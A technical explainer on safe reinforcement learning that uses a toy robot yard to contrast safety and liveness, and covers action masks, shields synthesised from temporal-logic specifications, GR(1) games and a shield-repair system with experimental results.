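# Guaranteeing that learned policies make progress by constraining their actions

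## Safety, liveness and the ways a policy can fail to make progress

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward. Over many rounds, the agent settles on a policy, which is a rule that gives the next action, or the probability of each possible next action, in each situation. The aim is usually a policy with high expected reward.

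High expected reward doesn't amount to a guarantee. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent has to try actions before it knows what they lead to, and that penalties for unsafe actions during training leave a trained agent free to choose one later. So engineers often take some actions away altogether. A mask is a rule that gives, at each step, the set of actions the agent may choose from. Those are the admissible actions, and they may depend on the current state alone or on the whole history so far. (A shield, roughly, is a mask that software computes from a formal specification and a model of the environment.)

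Masks are a well-understood way to keep bad things from happening. It is less clear whether they can also guarantee that something good eventually happens. Stating that question properly requires some vocabulary from computer science.

### States, policies and runs

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability of moving to each possible next state after each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Könighofer and colleagues use the example of a delivery drone that flies over a grid of cells in a southwest wind. If the drone heads north from one particular cell, it reaches the cell to the north with probability *p*, and the wind carries it northeast into a building with probability 1 − *p*. The process also has rewards, which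 matter for learning but not for the guarantees discussed here.

A run is an infinite sequence of alternating states and actions, starting with a state, that records one possible history. A policy can have many runs because both the policy and the environment may involve chance. A guarantee about a policy is a claim that some property holds for all of its runs or, in a weaker form, with probability one.

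A very small example is enough to show most of what can go wrong. A robot starts in a Yard, where it has four actions:

- *wait*: it stays in the Yard.
- *go*: it moves to the Dock, where its only action, *return*, brings it back to the Yard.
- *descend*: it moves to a Cellar, which is harmless but has no exit. All it can do there is wait.
- *ram*: it drives into a wall and ends in the state Crash, for good.

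The outcome of each action is certain, so any randomness comes from the policy. The robot must never crash, and it must visit the Dock infinitely often.

Temporal logic offers a compact way to write such duties down. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, brought this kind of logic to the verification of software, within a framework general enough, he noted, to cover programs that drive robots. Three operators in the modern notation will do:

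- **Always φ**, written G φ: φ holds now and at every later step.
- **Eventually φ**, written F φ: φ holds now or at some later step.
- **Always eventually φ**, written GF φ: at every step, φ holds then or at some step still to come. In an infinite run this means that φ holds infinitely often.

The robot must satisfy G ¬Crash ∧ GF Dock, where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The order of G and F matters because FG Dock would require the robot to eventually stay in the Dock forever, which the layout makes impossible.

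Pnueli sorted requirements by how many moments in time they must mention. An invariance, such as "never crash", mentions one, since it says that no crash happens at any time *t*. An eventuality mentions two, since it says that for every time *t*₁ at which a request arrives, there is a time *t*₂ ≥ *t*₁ at which the system grants it. The Dock duty is an eventuality in which every moment counts as a request. The difficulty with eventualities is that they set no limit on how late *t*₂ may come.

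### What the two words mean

The terms safety and liveness come from the study of programs that run at the same time. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, called a requirement that something will not happen a safety property and a requirement that something must happen a liveness property. His example of safety was partial correctness, which means that a program given correct input never stops with the wrong output. His example of liveness was termination, which is needed because a program that loops forever is partially correct but useless. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, explained that he needed broader notions than partial correctness and termination because most multiprocess algorithms, like the robot's policy, are not supposed to terminate.

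The exact definitions arrived later. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of infinite runs, namely the runs that satisfy it. Write α for a finite history, β for an infinite continuation, and αβ for the two joined together. Then:

- *P* is a **safety property** if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside *P* for every β. Once the violation has occurred, nothing later can repair it.
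- *P* is a **liveness property** if every finite history α has some continuation β such that αβ is in *P*. No finite history is beyond repair.

A quick way to tell safety from liveness is to ask whether a finite piece of a run could prove that the property fails. When a safety property fails, some finite piece always proves it, but no finite piece can prove that a liveness property fails (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023, *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*). "Never crash" is a safety property because the first crash proves that the property has failed. "Always eventually Dock" is a liveness property because, even after a million steps without a visit, visits could begin at the next step and never stop. A bad thing must also happen at some identifiable point, whereas a good thing may consist of infinitely many events spread over the whole run, as the visits to Dock do.

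Many properties, including the robot's full duty, are neither safety nor liveness properties. The duty isn't a liveness property because a crash violates it at a particular step, and it isn't a safety property because waiting forever also violates it, but at no particular step. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is nevertheless the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, with safety properties as closed sets and liveness properties as dense ones, but there is also a short elementary proof.

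For any property *P*, let *C* be the set of runs whose every finite beginning has at least one continuation in *P*. *C* is the smallest safety property that contains *P*. Let *L* contain every run except those that are in *C* but not in *P*. The runs in both *C* and *L* are exactly those in *P*. To show that *L* is a liveness property, let α be any finite history. If α has a continuation in *P*, that run is also in *L*. If it has none, no run that begins with α is in *C*, so every such run is in *L*. Either way, α has a continuation in *L*, as liveness requires.

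For the robot, let *P* contain the runs that obey the layout of the Yard and fulfil both duties. *C* then contains the runs that obey the layout and never enter Crash or the Cellar, since a history that includes the Cellar has no continuation that fulfils the Dock duty. The only runs in *C* but not in *P* are those in which the robot, after finitely many trips, waits in the Yard forever, so the liveness requirement only has to rule these out. Given the layout, a goal that looked like pure liveness therefore includes the safety requirement "stay out of the Cellar".

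Two liveness properties can contradict each other. For example, "eventually stay in the Yard for good" and "always eventually Dock" are both liveness properties, but no run satisfies both. Alpern and Schneider report that Gordon Plotkin, the computer scientist who had suggested the topological view to them, was unhappy with their definition for this reason. Keeping each of two goals achievable therefore doesn't ensure that both can be achieved together.

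### Why a deadline changes the class

"Reach the Dock within 10 steps" is stricter than "eventually reach the Dock", and it is a safety property, not a liveness property. Once ten steps have passed without a visit, no continuation can repair that, so a violation always shows after finitely many steps. The same is true of any fixed deadline, even a billion steps. Könighofer and colleagues accordingly list a drone requirement, "The UAV must reach the target within 30 minutes", among safety properties. "Eventually reach the Dock" is the union of these requirements over all whole-number deadlines, and after any finite wait infinitely many of those deadlines are still open.

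Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, traced the shift to the progress of time. If time must keep advancing, a requirement with a deadline will either be met or visibly violated. He therefore defined safety and liveness relative to a background condition, such as the continued progress of time. The Cellar is a similar case, where the background condition is the layout of the Yard.

According to *From Liveness to Promptness*, designers tend to read "eventually" as "within *k* steps" for some unknown *k*, although the logic sets no such bound. The paper adds an operator, prompt-eventually, that does require one. The two differ in the Yard if the robot waits one step before its first trip, two before its second, three before its third, and so on. It then visits the Dock infinitely often, but no number *k* limits the wait.

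One should at least prove that a policy eventually reaches its goal, because a policy that never does misses every deadline. Such a proof also tends to be easier than proving that the policy meets a deadline, because it doesn't have to account for every step on the way. But it puts no limit on how long the policy takes. Where timing matters, the specification should include a deadline, which gives an action mask a definite violation to prevent.

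The two classes also need different kinds of proof. To prove safety, one finds an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves. To prove liveness, one needs a well-foundedness argument, which shows that some quantity, such as a whole number, keeps decreasing until the good thing happens and can't decrease forever. An invariant alone doesn't prove liveness, since a robot parked in the Yard preserves many invariants without making progress.

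### Deadlock, livelock and starvation

Concurrent programming has separate names for the ways a system can fail to make progress, and these names also apply to an agent with an action mask.

In a **deadlock**, no action is admissible. Alpern and Schneider class freedom from deadlock as a safety property because a deadlock happens at a definite moment. Pnueli likewise expressed freedom from deadlock as an invariance. He listed the finitely many combinations of program positions in which every processor could be stuck waiting, and required that the system never deadlock in any of them.

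In a **livelock**, the policy keeps acting but never reaches its goal or, if the goal recurs, eventually stops reaching it. In **starvation**, one claimant makes no progress while the system as a whole carries on. Freedom from either is a liveness property. Writers on mutual exclusion, the problem of making programs take turns at a shared resource, often use "deadlock freedom" to mean that some waiting program eventually gets its turn, which also rules out livelock. For masks, the useful sense of "deadlock" is the narrow one, an empty set of admissible actions.

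A deadlock in the Yard takes two rules that each look reasonable. Suppose a designer, keen on progress, bans *wait* in the Yard along with *ram* and *descend*. A colleague who wants other vehicles to have a turn at the Dock then bans *go* on the first step after a return. The run is:

Yard → *go* → Dock → *return* → Yard → nothing admissible

The robot hasn't crashed and never will, but it is deadlocked because the mask has removed all four actions available at this point. Allowing *wait* for that single step would remove the deadlock.

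Now suppose the mask bans only *ram*. The following run is possible:

Yard → *descend* → Cellar → *wait* → Cellar → *wait* → Cellar → …

At least one action is admissible at every step, and nothing bad ever happens if "bad" means a crash. But after the first action, no policy can reach the Dock.

With both *ram* and *descend* banned, one failure is left:

Yard → *wait* → Yard → *wait* → Yard → *wait* → Yard → …

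The Dock is one step away throughout, and *go* is always admissible. A learner that receives a small penalty for each trip, and hasn't yet learned the value of reaching the Dock, could well settle into this behaviour. Both this run and the one in the Cellar are livelocks, but the robot in the Yard could escape at any moment by choosing a better action, while the robot in the Cellar needed to choose differently before it got there.

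Alpern and Schneider turn a run that stops into an infinite one by repeating its final state. If the record contains only states, a robot deadlocked in the Yard is then indistinguishable from one that chooses to wait there forever, because both records end with "Yard" repeated endlessly. Recording the actions as well distinguishes the two.

Starvation requires at least two competing goals. If the Yard has a second dock, to the west, the robot can be required to visit both docks infinitely often. A robot that shuttles forever between the Yard and the original Dock stays busy but starves the western dock by never visiting it.

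### Three questions to ask of any guarantee

All the runs in the table below satisfy "never crash", so that guarantee alone is not enough to distinguish them. We also need to check whether some action is always admissible, whether the goal stays achievable, and whether the policy achieves it.

| Run | Some action always admissible? | Goal stays achievable? | Goal achieved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock after one trip | No | No | No |
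| Stuck in the Cellar | Yes | No | No |
| Waits in the Yard forever | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alternates *go* and *return* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Achievable" here means achievable through admissible actions. The term needs a more careful definition when the environment is uncertain, because a route to the goal that depends on luck is weaker than a strategy that works whatever the environment does. In the Yard, the questions get strictly harder from left to right. A robot loses its last admissible action, or its last route to the Dock, at a definite step, and a mask can in principle block the action that causes the loss, but the robot that waits forever never takes such a step.

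## Masks and shields that enforce safety

Whether a mask can help a policy make progress depends on how it affects the learner and how software decides which actions to remove.

### How a mask enters a learning algorithm

Many learning algorithms store the policy in a neural network that gives every action a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. A mask sets the terms for inadmissible actions to zero before the division:

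π(*a* | *s*) = *m*(*s*, *a*) · exp(*z*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ *m*(*s*, *b*) · exp(*z*(*s*, *b*))

Here *z*(*s*, *a*) is the score of action *a* in state *s*, *m*(*s*, *a*) is 1 if the action is admissible and 0 if it isn't, and the sum runs over all actions *b*. Suppose a robot in the Yard would choose *wait* with probability 0.4, *go* with 0.2, *descend* with 0.1 and *ram* with 0.3. If a mask removes *ram*, the other three probabilities are each divided by 0.7, so their ratios stay the same.

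Policy gradient methods train such a network by changing its parameters in small steps that raise expected reward. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, showed that the policy gradient is still valid with masking, because the mask acts as a state-dependent differentiable function in the calculation of the action probabilities. An inadmissible action has probability zero and contributes nothing to the gradient.

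In Q-learning, the network instead estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards counting for less. The mask then applies in three places, as Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) explain in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Random exploration draws only from the admissible actions, and the greedy choice takes the best of them. The update moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best admissible action in the next state. If the update also considered inadmissible actions, an inflated estimate for *ram* could make the Yard look better than it is, and the robot would never correct the estimate because it is never allowed to ram anything.

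### Masking, replacement and projection

A mask acts before the agent chooses. Other methods let the agent propose any action and then change the proposal if it is unsafe. Krasowski and colleagues sort methods with hard safety guarantees into three classes:

- Action masking lets the agent choose only from actions that a check has verified as safe.
- Action replacement swaps an unsafe proposal for a safe action, which may be a random one or a fixed failsafe such as braking.
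- Action projection swaps it for the closest safe action. This requires a measure of distance between actions, which makes sense for steering angles but not obviously for *wait*, *go* and *descend*.

The choice affects how often the agent takes each of the remaining actions. For the robot in the Yard, the probabilities become:

| Method | *wait* | *go* | *descend* | *ram* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
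| Masking | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Replacement by *wait* | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

The last row matters for progress because the override can cause a livelock. If the policy proposes *ram* at every step and the system always substitutes *wait*, the robot stays safe but never leaves the Yard.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three classes on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a small quadrotor steady, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. None of the three violated safety, whereas the unprotected agents kept doing so even after training had converged. On the quadrotor, the harder task, replacement earned the most reward on average, and adding a penalty for each unsafe proposal increased that reward further. Masking may have been at a disadvantage because its continuous-action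 version could handle only box-shaped sets of safe actions. Both tasks also require the agent to hold a position, so the results can't show whether any of the methods makes an agent stall on its way to a goal.

### From a specification to a shield

All these methods need a way to tell which actions are safe. Looking one step ahead isn't enough, because a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute which actions are safe in advance, from a specification and a rough model of the environment.

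A hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres illustrates the method. Each second, an agent decides whether the inflow valve should be open or closed. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The energy needed for heating depends on the water level, but the agent isn't told how and must learn this itself.

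The construction has five steps.

1. **Turn the specification into a safety automaton.** This is a finite machine that reads an observation and an action at each step and enters an error state when the specification is violated. For the tank, it has to remember how long ago the valve last changed.
2. **Build an abstraction of the environment.** This second finite machine describes which observations can follow which actions. It may allow behaviour that never occurs in reality, but it must include everything that does. The tank's abstraction needs the ranges of inflow and outflow, but no probabilities and nothing about energy.
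3. **Combine the two into a game.** A game state pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the abstraction. In each round the environment picks an observation *l* and the agent answers with an action *a*, which together determine the next game state δ(*g*, *l*, *a*). The agent loses if it violates the specification while the environment is still behaving as the abstraction allows. If the environment breaks the abstraction first, the agent wins by default. The tank's game has 602 states.
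4. **Find the winning region.** Start with the set *W* of all game states that aren't violations. Remove any state in which the environment has an observation that leaves the agent with no action leading back into *W*. Repeat with the smaller *W* until a round removes nothing.
5. **Read off the admissible actions.** In game state *g*, after observation *l*, the shield admits every action *a* for which δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) is in *W*.

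For the fourth step, Alshiekh and colleagues use a standard method. Könighofer and colleagues describe it from the opposite direction, starting with the unsafe states and working backwards to add every state from which the environment can force the agent into the set. This takes time proportional to the size of the game graph, but the graph can be very large because its states combine those of two machines.

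For the tank, the resulting shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, in which up to 6 litres can flow in while nothing flows out. From 93 litres the level can reach 99 at most, but from 94 it could reach 100 and overflow. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. If the valve closes at 4 litres, up to 3 litres may drain before it can open again, which leaves at least 1. Closing it at 3 litres could empty the tank.

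Closing the valve at 3 litres would do no harm if nobody drew any water for three seconds. The shield blocks this action anyway because the abstraction allows the worst case and the agent cannot rule it out.

### What the deadlock proof covers

Alshiekh and colleagues require a correct shield to permit only runs that satisfy the specification and to allow at least one action at every step. The second requirement, freedom from deadlock, follows from how step 4 ends.

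Suppose the game is in a state *g* in *W*, and the environment picks any observation *l*. At least one action leads back into *W*, because otherwise step 4 would have removed *g*, and the shield admits that action. Whichever admissible action the agent picks, the next state is again in *W*, so the same argument applies at every later step. The argument requires only that the initial state is in *W*. If it isn't, the environment can force a violation, and no shield can enforce the specification.

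Nothing in this argument refers to a goal, so it rules out deadlock but not livelock.

In the Yard example, if the construction is given only the safety half of the robot's duty, "never crash", the automaton has one safe state and one error state. The abstraction is the layout itself, since every action has only one possible outcome. *W* contains the Yard, the Dock and the Cellar at the start of step 4. Each has an action that avoids Crash (*wait* in the Yard, *return* at the Dock and *wait* in the Cellar), so the first round removes nothing. The shield therefore blocks only *ram*, so the livelocks in the Cellar and the Yard both remain possible.

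Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action would create a risk of violating the specification that no later choice could remove. Since neither *descend* nor *wait* ever leads to a crash, a shield with this property must allow both. Blocking *descend* requires a specification that mentions the Dock. Shields that keep a goal achievable start from such a specification.

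Adding restrictions without such a specification can force the livelock that the Yard's shield only permits. Krasowski and colleagues warn that if a safety check is too conservative, the mask may leave the agent with only trivial safe actions, such as standing at the side of the road forever.

### When a safety shield forces action

The tank's shield leaves options open, but it also makes the agent open the valve when the water is low enough, because running dry is itself a safety violation. Unlike in the Yard, doing nothing in the tank eventually leads to something bad. Similarly, Alshiekh and colleagues' shield for the Atari game *Seaquest* required a submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out.

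Even so, the tank's shield doesn't guarantee that the level will return to 4 litres. If water flows in and out at 1 litre per second, the level never changes and the valve stays open indefinitely. This still satisfies the specification, which only requires that the tank not run dry.

A deadline would make it unsafe to wait too long in the Yard. Suppose the robot must visit the Dock at least once every 10 steps. The safety automaton counts the steps since the last visit and enters its error state if the count reaches 10 when the robot is not at the Dock. In the Cellar at count 9, the robot's only action leads to an error, so the first round of step 4 removes that state. The second round removes the Cellar at count 8, the third at count 7, and so on until no Cellar state is left. The shield then blocks *descend* at every count. In the Yard at count 9, it also blocks *wait*, which leaves only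 *go*.

The same algorithm can force progress if the specification sets a fixed deadline, but not if it only requires progress eventually, because then there is no error state to work back from.

### Before or after the learner

Alshiekh and colleagues propose placing the shield either before or after the learner. A preemptive shield, now often called a pre-shield, comes before the learner and gives it the list of admissible actions, so it works as a mask. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, comes after the learner and overrides unsafe choices, so it is a form of action replacement.

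The preemptive version needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask. The post-posed version works with any learning algorithm or an already trained policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield. Its drawback is that the agent may choose one action and observe the result of another. The designer can penalise the rejected action or assign it the reward from its replacement. Neither option guarantees that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

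The post-posed shield can also take a ranked list of actions and execute the first safe one. In a 15 × 9 grid world, a robot had to visit two coloured regions in order while avoiding walls and a moving opponent. Only the shielded agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best path. The other shielded agents were just as safe but took worse routes, because the reward encouraged visiting the regions but the shield did not enforce it.

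Either way, the shield and the environment together form a new Markov decision process. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges on this one, as long as the shield's rules don't change during training and the learner can see the shield's state. In the Yard with a deadline, for example, the learner would need to see the count as well as its location, or *wait* would seem to be available at random.

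Convergence here means convergence to the policy with the highest expected reward among those the shield allows. If each trip carries a small penalty that the reward for reaching the Dock doesn't outweigh, the best policy under the "never crash" shield is to wait in the Yard forever, and a perfect learner would converge to it.

### What masking does to learning

Masks can still help an agent reach its goal in practice, mainly by keeping it from wasting attempts on invalid actions. Huang and Ontañón found that masking kept working well as the number of invalid actions grew. Agents that were instead penalized for invalid actions sometimes struggled to find even their first reward.

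Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, offer an explanation for why training without a mask goes badly. Some actions, such as descending a staircase, are useless in all but a few states. An agent that hasn't found a staircase yet learns to score the action lower after each failed attempt. Because the network uses the same parameters for all states, the action's score also drops at staircases the agent hasn't reached.

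They prove a bound on this effect for policies whose scores are linear in a shared set of features. With *n* actions, the probability of choosing the action at the staircase, where it would finally work, is at most exp(−*K*)/*n* after *T* updates. Here *K* is the sum of the suppression from each update. The proof assumes that the action is always worse than some valid alternative in the states visited so far, and that the features of those states overlap with those of the staircase.

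The effect was large in Craftax, a crafting and dungeon game with 43 actions. Without a mask, the probability of descending when standing at a staircase fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a mask, it remained between roughly 0.5 and 1. Masking helped progress mostly by saving time on rare but necessary steps. The unmasked agent eventually recovered, so the final scores differed much less, with the largest network reaching 45.6 with masking and 43.9 without.

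Studies conflict on what happens when the mask is removed after training. Huang and Ontañón report that their agents still behaved usefully. In Craftax, Zabounidis and colleagues saw returns collapse to −0.9 for all three network types they tried, and agents in a much simpler corridor task also failed. They attribute this to the network never having to learn which actions are valid in which states. Differences between the environments may explain the conflicting results, but it would be unwise to rely on a policy to behave well without its mask.

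They remedy this by training the network to predict the mask as well. With predicted masks, the largest network scored 43.2 in Craftax, close to the unmasked agent. The predictions were about 99% accurate, which is enough for a good score but not to prove safety, because a safety check must never accept an unsafe action. It may wrongly reject some safe ones, as Krasowski and colleagues note.

Shields can speed up learning for the same reason other masks can, but they do not always do so. Könighofer and colleagues caution that visiting unsafe states sometimes helps an agent understand its task, and that a restrictive shield may keep it from finding the best policy.

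### Current tools

Until recently, using a shield meant writing a formal model and connecting a verification program to the learning code by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that removes much of this work. It works with Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments, and can place a shield before or after the learner.

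The user gives TempestPy a model, a safety property and a limit on acceptable risk. Before training, the library computes the risk of every action in every state once, and it admits the actions within the limit. These shields can therefore be probabilistic, unlike the one for the water tank. If every action in some state exceeds the limit, TempestPy relaxes the safety requirement and admits the least risky ones, so the mask is never empty. Alshiekh and colleagues give a stronger guarantee against deadlock, because they prove that the agent never reaches such a state.

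Pranger and Könighofer tested the library on small grid worlds, averaging results over five training runs. In one grid world, the agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. Shielded agents earned high rewards early in training with few accidents, while the unshielded agent learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling into the lava. In another, an opponent patrolled the grid, and the shield allowed no risk of capture. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, but the unshielded one never learned to evade the opponent. In both cases the shield dealt only with safety, and the agent's incentive to reach the goal was a reward of 1 for getting there.

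The models remain the main obstacle. The library generates them automatically for its own grid worlds, but users have to write them for anything else, and because it lists every state, it can only handle small environments. Sometimes even checking a single action takes a lot of computation. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) gives the example of civil engineering, where it may take extensive simulation to find out whether a design change is permissible. The paper's algorithms learn the mask by trying actions, some of them invalid, so they suit a design program better than a robot that could hit a wall.

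## Keeping the goal achievable

A shield must start from the full specification, G ¬Crash ∧ GF Dock, to keep the robot out of the Cellar. This requires a different algorithm from that of Alshiekh and colleagues, which uses only the safety part of a specification.

The new algorithm produces a liveness-preserving shield. After any history that such a shield allows, the agent still has a strategy that uses only admissible actions and satisfies the specification whatever the environment does. The agent doesn't have to follow that strategy, so it may never reach the goal even though the goal stays achievable.

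### A loop inside the loop

A Büchi objective requires visiting a set of goal states, *F*, infinitely often. For the robot, *F* contains only the Dock. For any set *Z* of game states, let Pre(*Z*) be the set of states in which, whatever observation the environment picks, the agent has an action whose next state is in *Z*.

For a safety property, the algorithm starts with all the safe states and keeps removing those outside Pre(*W*). A Büchi objective needs a second loop inside the first:

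1. Let *W* contain all game states.
2. Let *T* contain the goal states in Pre(*W*), which are the ones from which the agent can carry on inside *W*.
3. Add every state in Pre(*T*) to *T*, and repeat until *T* stops growing.
4. If *T* is smaller than *W*, replace *W* with *T* and go back to step 2. Otherwise, *W* is the winning region.

The μ-calculus, a logic for computing with sets of states, has a one-line formula for this:

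ν*W*. μ*T*. (*F* ∩ Pre(*W*)) ∪ Pre(*T*)

The symbol μ stands for the smallest set that the expression leaves unchanged, which one finds by starting with nothing and adding states. The symbol ν stands for the largest such set, which one finds by starting with everything and removing states. In the Yard, the computation takes two passes:

| Pass | *W* at the start | *T* in step 2 | *T* after step 3 |
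|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yard, Dock, Cellar, Crash | Dock | Dock, Yard |
| 2 | Dock, Yard | Dock | Dock, Yard |

The first pass drops the Cellar and Crash because no route leads from either one to the Dock, so the ban on crashing doesn't need a separate rule. The second pass changes nothing, and the algorithm stops.

The shield allows exactly the actions that keep the robot in the winning region. In the Yard, it therefore blocks *descend* as well as *ram*. It allows *go*, but also *wait*, which leads back to the Yard, itself in the winning region. The runs it allows are exactly those in *C*, the smallest safety property that contains the robot's duty. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, the shield enforces the safety part of the duty and leaves the liveness part to the policy.

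The goal stays achievable because from any state that joins *T* in step 3, the agent can force the game into a state that joined earlier. By repeating this, it reaches a goal state after finitely many steps. From there it can force the game back into *W* and start again. The shield allows all these moves because they stay inside *W*. The order in which states join *T* also shows that *wait* brings the robot no closer to the Dock. A shield could use that information to force progress, but this one discards it.

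The Yard is so simple that the outer loop does little. Suppose instead that the Dock's only exit were a trapdoor to the Cellar. The first pass would still keep the Yard and the Dock, because the robot could reach the Dock once. In the second pass, the Dock would have no move into *W*, so *T* would be empty, and so would the winning region. The outer loop distinguishes reaching a goal once from reaching it infinitely often.

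Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, point out that a requirement to keep a goal reachable depends on which continuations are possible, so it can't be checked on a single run alone. The shield in the Yard always leaves a continuation that visits the Dock. But if a policy never chooses *go*, the policy and the shield together produce a single run, which has no continuation that visits the Dock. A guarantee about the mask therefore doesn't necessarily hold for a policy that uses only some of the admissible actions.

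### Assumptions about the environment

Suppose someone else operates a gate in front of the Dock, and *go* works only while the gate is open. If the gate may stay closed forever, the robot can't guarantee its visits, so the winning region is empty and no liveness-preserving shield exists.

The designer can rescue the specification by assuming that the gate opens infinitely often. This is a fairness assumption, which means that it stops the environment from withholding something forever. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, study specifications in which assumptions of this kind imply guarantees of the same form:

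(GF *p*₁ ∧ … ∧ GF *p*ₘ) → (GF *q*₁ ∧ … ∧ GF *q*ₙ)

Each *p* is something the environment must do infinitely often, and each *q* is something the system must then do infinitely often. This class is called General Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). Safety rules for either side determine which moves are legal in the game.

For the gate, *p*₁ is "the gate is open" and *q*₁ is "the robot is at the Dock". Solving the game takes a third nested loop, which lets the agent hold its position while an assumption is unfulfilled. If the gate is closed, the robot waits. Either the gate opens and the robot goes through, or the gate stays closed forever, which violates the assumption and makes the implication true. The Cellar is still excluded, because the gate could keep opening while the robot stayed underground.

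This class is popular because it takes little computation to solve. Bloem and colleagues give a bound of *O*(*mnN*²) symbolic steps for a game with *N* states, where one symbolic step is roughly one use of Pre. For arbitrary formulas of temporal logic, the time grows doubly exponentially, like 2 to the power of 2ᵏ for a formula of length *k*. The standard method translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, whose choices can depend on how the run will continue. An agent in the middle of a game can't see how the run will continue, so the method then converts the automaton into a deterministic one. Each translation can produce an automaton exponentially larger than its input.

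GR(1) avoids both because the user supplies the assumptions and guarantees as deterministic automata. However, the game combines all these automata, so *N* can grow exponentially with their number, and some temporal-logic requirements don't fit the format. Bloem and colleagues argue that the format is still broad enough for real designs, and they used it to synthesise an industrial bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared connection.

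### Winning by obstruction

An implication is also true when its left-hand side is false. An agent can therefore satisfy the specification without achieving its goal if it can stop the environment from behaving as assumed.

Majumdar and colleagues show this happening in a maze of two rows and three columns, where only the middle column connects the rows. One robot has to visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. A second robot, which plays the environment, has to visit the other two infinitely often. The first robot can rely on the second to clear the middle column eventually, so a sensible strategy is to wait and then cross.

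The synthesis tool slugs found a different strategy. Once the second robot had moved to the upper row, the first robot drove into the lower left corner, which the second robot needed to visit, and stayed there forever. In other cases, it parked in the middle column. Both moves prevented the second robot from fulfilling the assumption, so the first had no obligation left.

A shield computed from such a specification would have the same flaw. The states in which the robot obstructs its neighbour belong to the winning region, so the shield would let a learner enter them and stay. Majumdar and colleagues therefore also require that the environment always remain able to fulfil the assumptions made about it. Their algorithm uses four nested loops instead of three, but its asymptotic running time is still quadratic in the number of states.

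### Repairing a shield when an assumption fails

Assumptions can also be wrong without any help from the agent. RepairRL, a shielding system from 2025 that its developers revised in 2026, changes a GR(1) specification while the agent is running. It computes the winning region, blocks the actions that leave it, and checks each observation against the assumptions. When an observation contradicts an assumption, repair proceeds as follows:

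1. A program for inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples, weakens the assumptions until they permit the history that has just occurred.
2. A synthesis tool checks whether the agent can still fulfil its guarantees under the weaker assumptions.
3. If it can't, the tool produces a counterstrategy, which is a way for the environment to force a failure. The learning program uses counterstrategies to weaken the guarantees until the agent can fulfil them.
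4. The tool computes a new winning region and with it a new shield.

The checker can't detect a broken liveness assumption, such as the assumption that a gate opens infinitely often. The developers suggest issuing a warning after a long wait, but the warning doesn't trigger a repair by itself.

Proposition 2 in the RepairRL work covers how much the shield interferes. The winning region contains every state from which the agent has a strategy that guarantees the specification, so the shield has to block all actions that leave the region and no others. This keeps liveness achievable but doesn't enforce it, since an action that only postpones the goal stays inside the region. One proof sketch in the appendix treats every run under the repaired shield as satisfying the full specification, provided the assumptions hold. That is correct for the safety rules but not for liveness, because a robot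 can keep waiting in the Yard and never reach its goal.

The first experiment, Minepump, concerns a mine that fills with water and sometimes with methane. The original specification has two rules: if the water is high, the pump must run at the next step, and if there is methane, it must not. The rules are compatible only because the specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. This was true during training but not in deployment, where the shield was left with no admissible action. RepairRL dropped the assumption and changed the first rule to require pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane. The logic alone doesn't settle which rule to weaken, so the choice reflects the developers' judgement that pumping in methane is the greater danger.

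The learner was a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network. The developers trained it for 200,000 steps with each of ten random seeds. They also tested fixed controllers without any learning and two methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, that limit expected violations during training instead of blocking actions. The deployment results were:

| Agent | Reward | Share of episodes obeying both repaired rules |
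|---|---|---|
| DQN without a shield | −672 | 0 |
| DQN with the original shield | −747 | 0 |
| DQN with RepairRL | −765 | 1.00 |
| Fixed controller for the repaired rules | −1018 | 1.00 |
| CPO | −780 | 0.01 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −691 | 0.01 |

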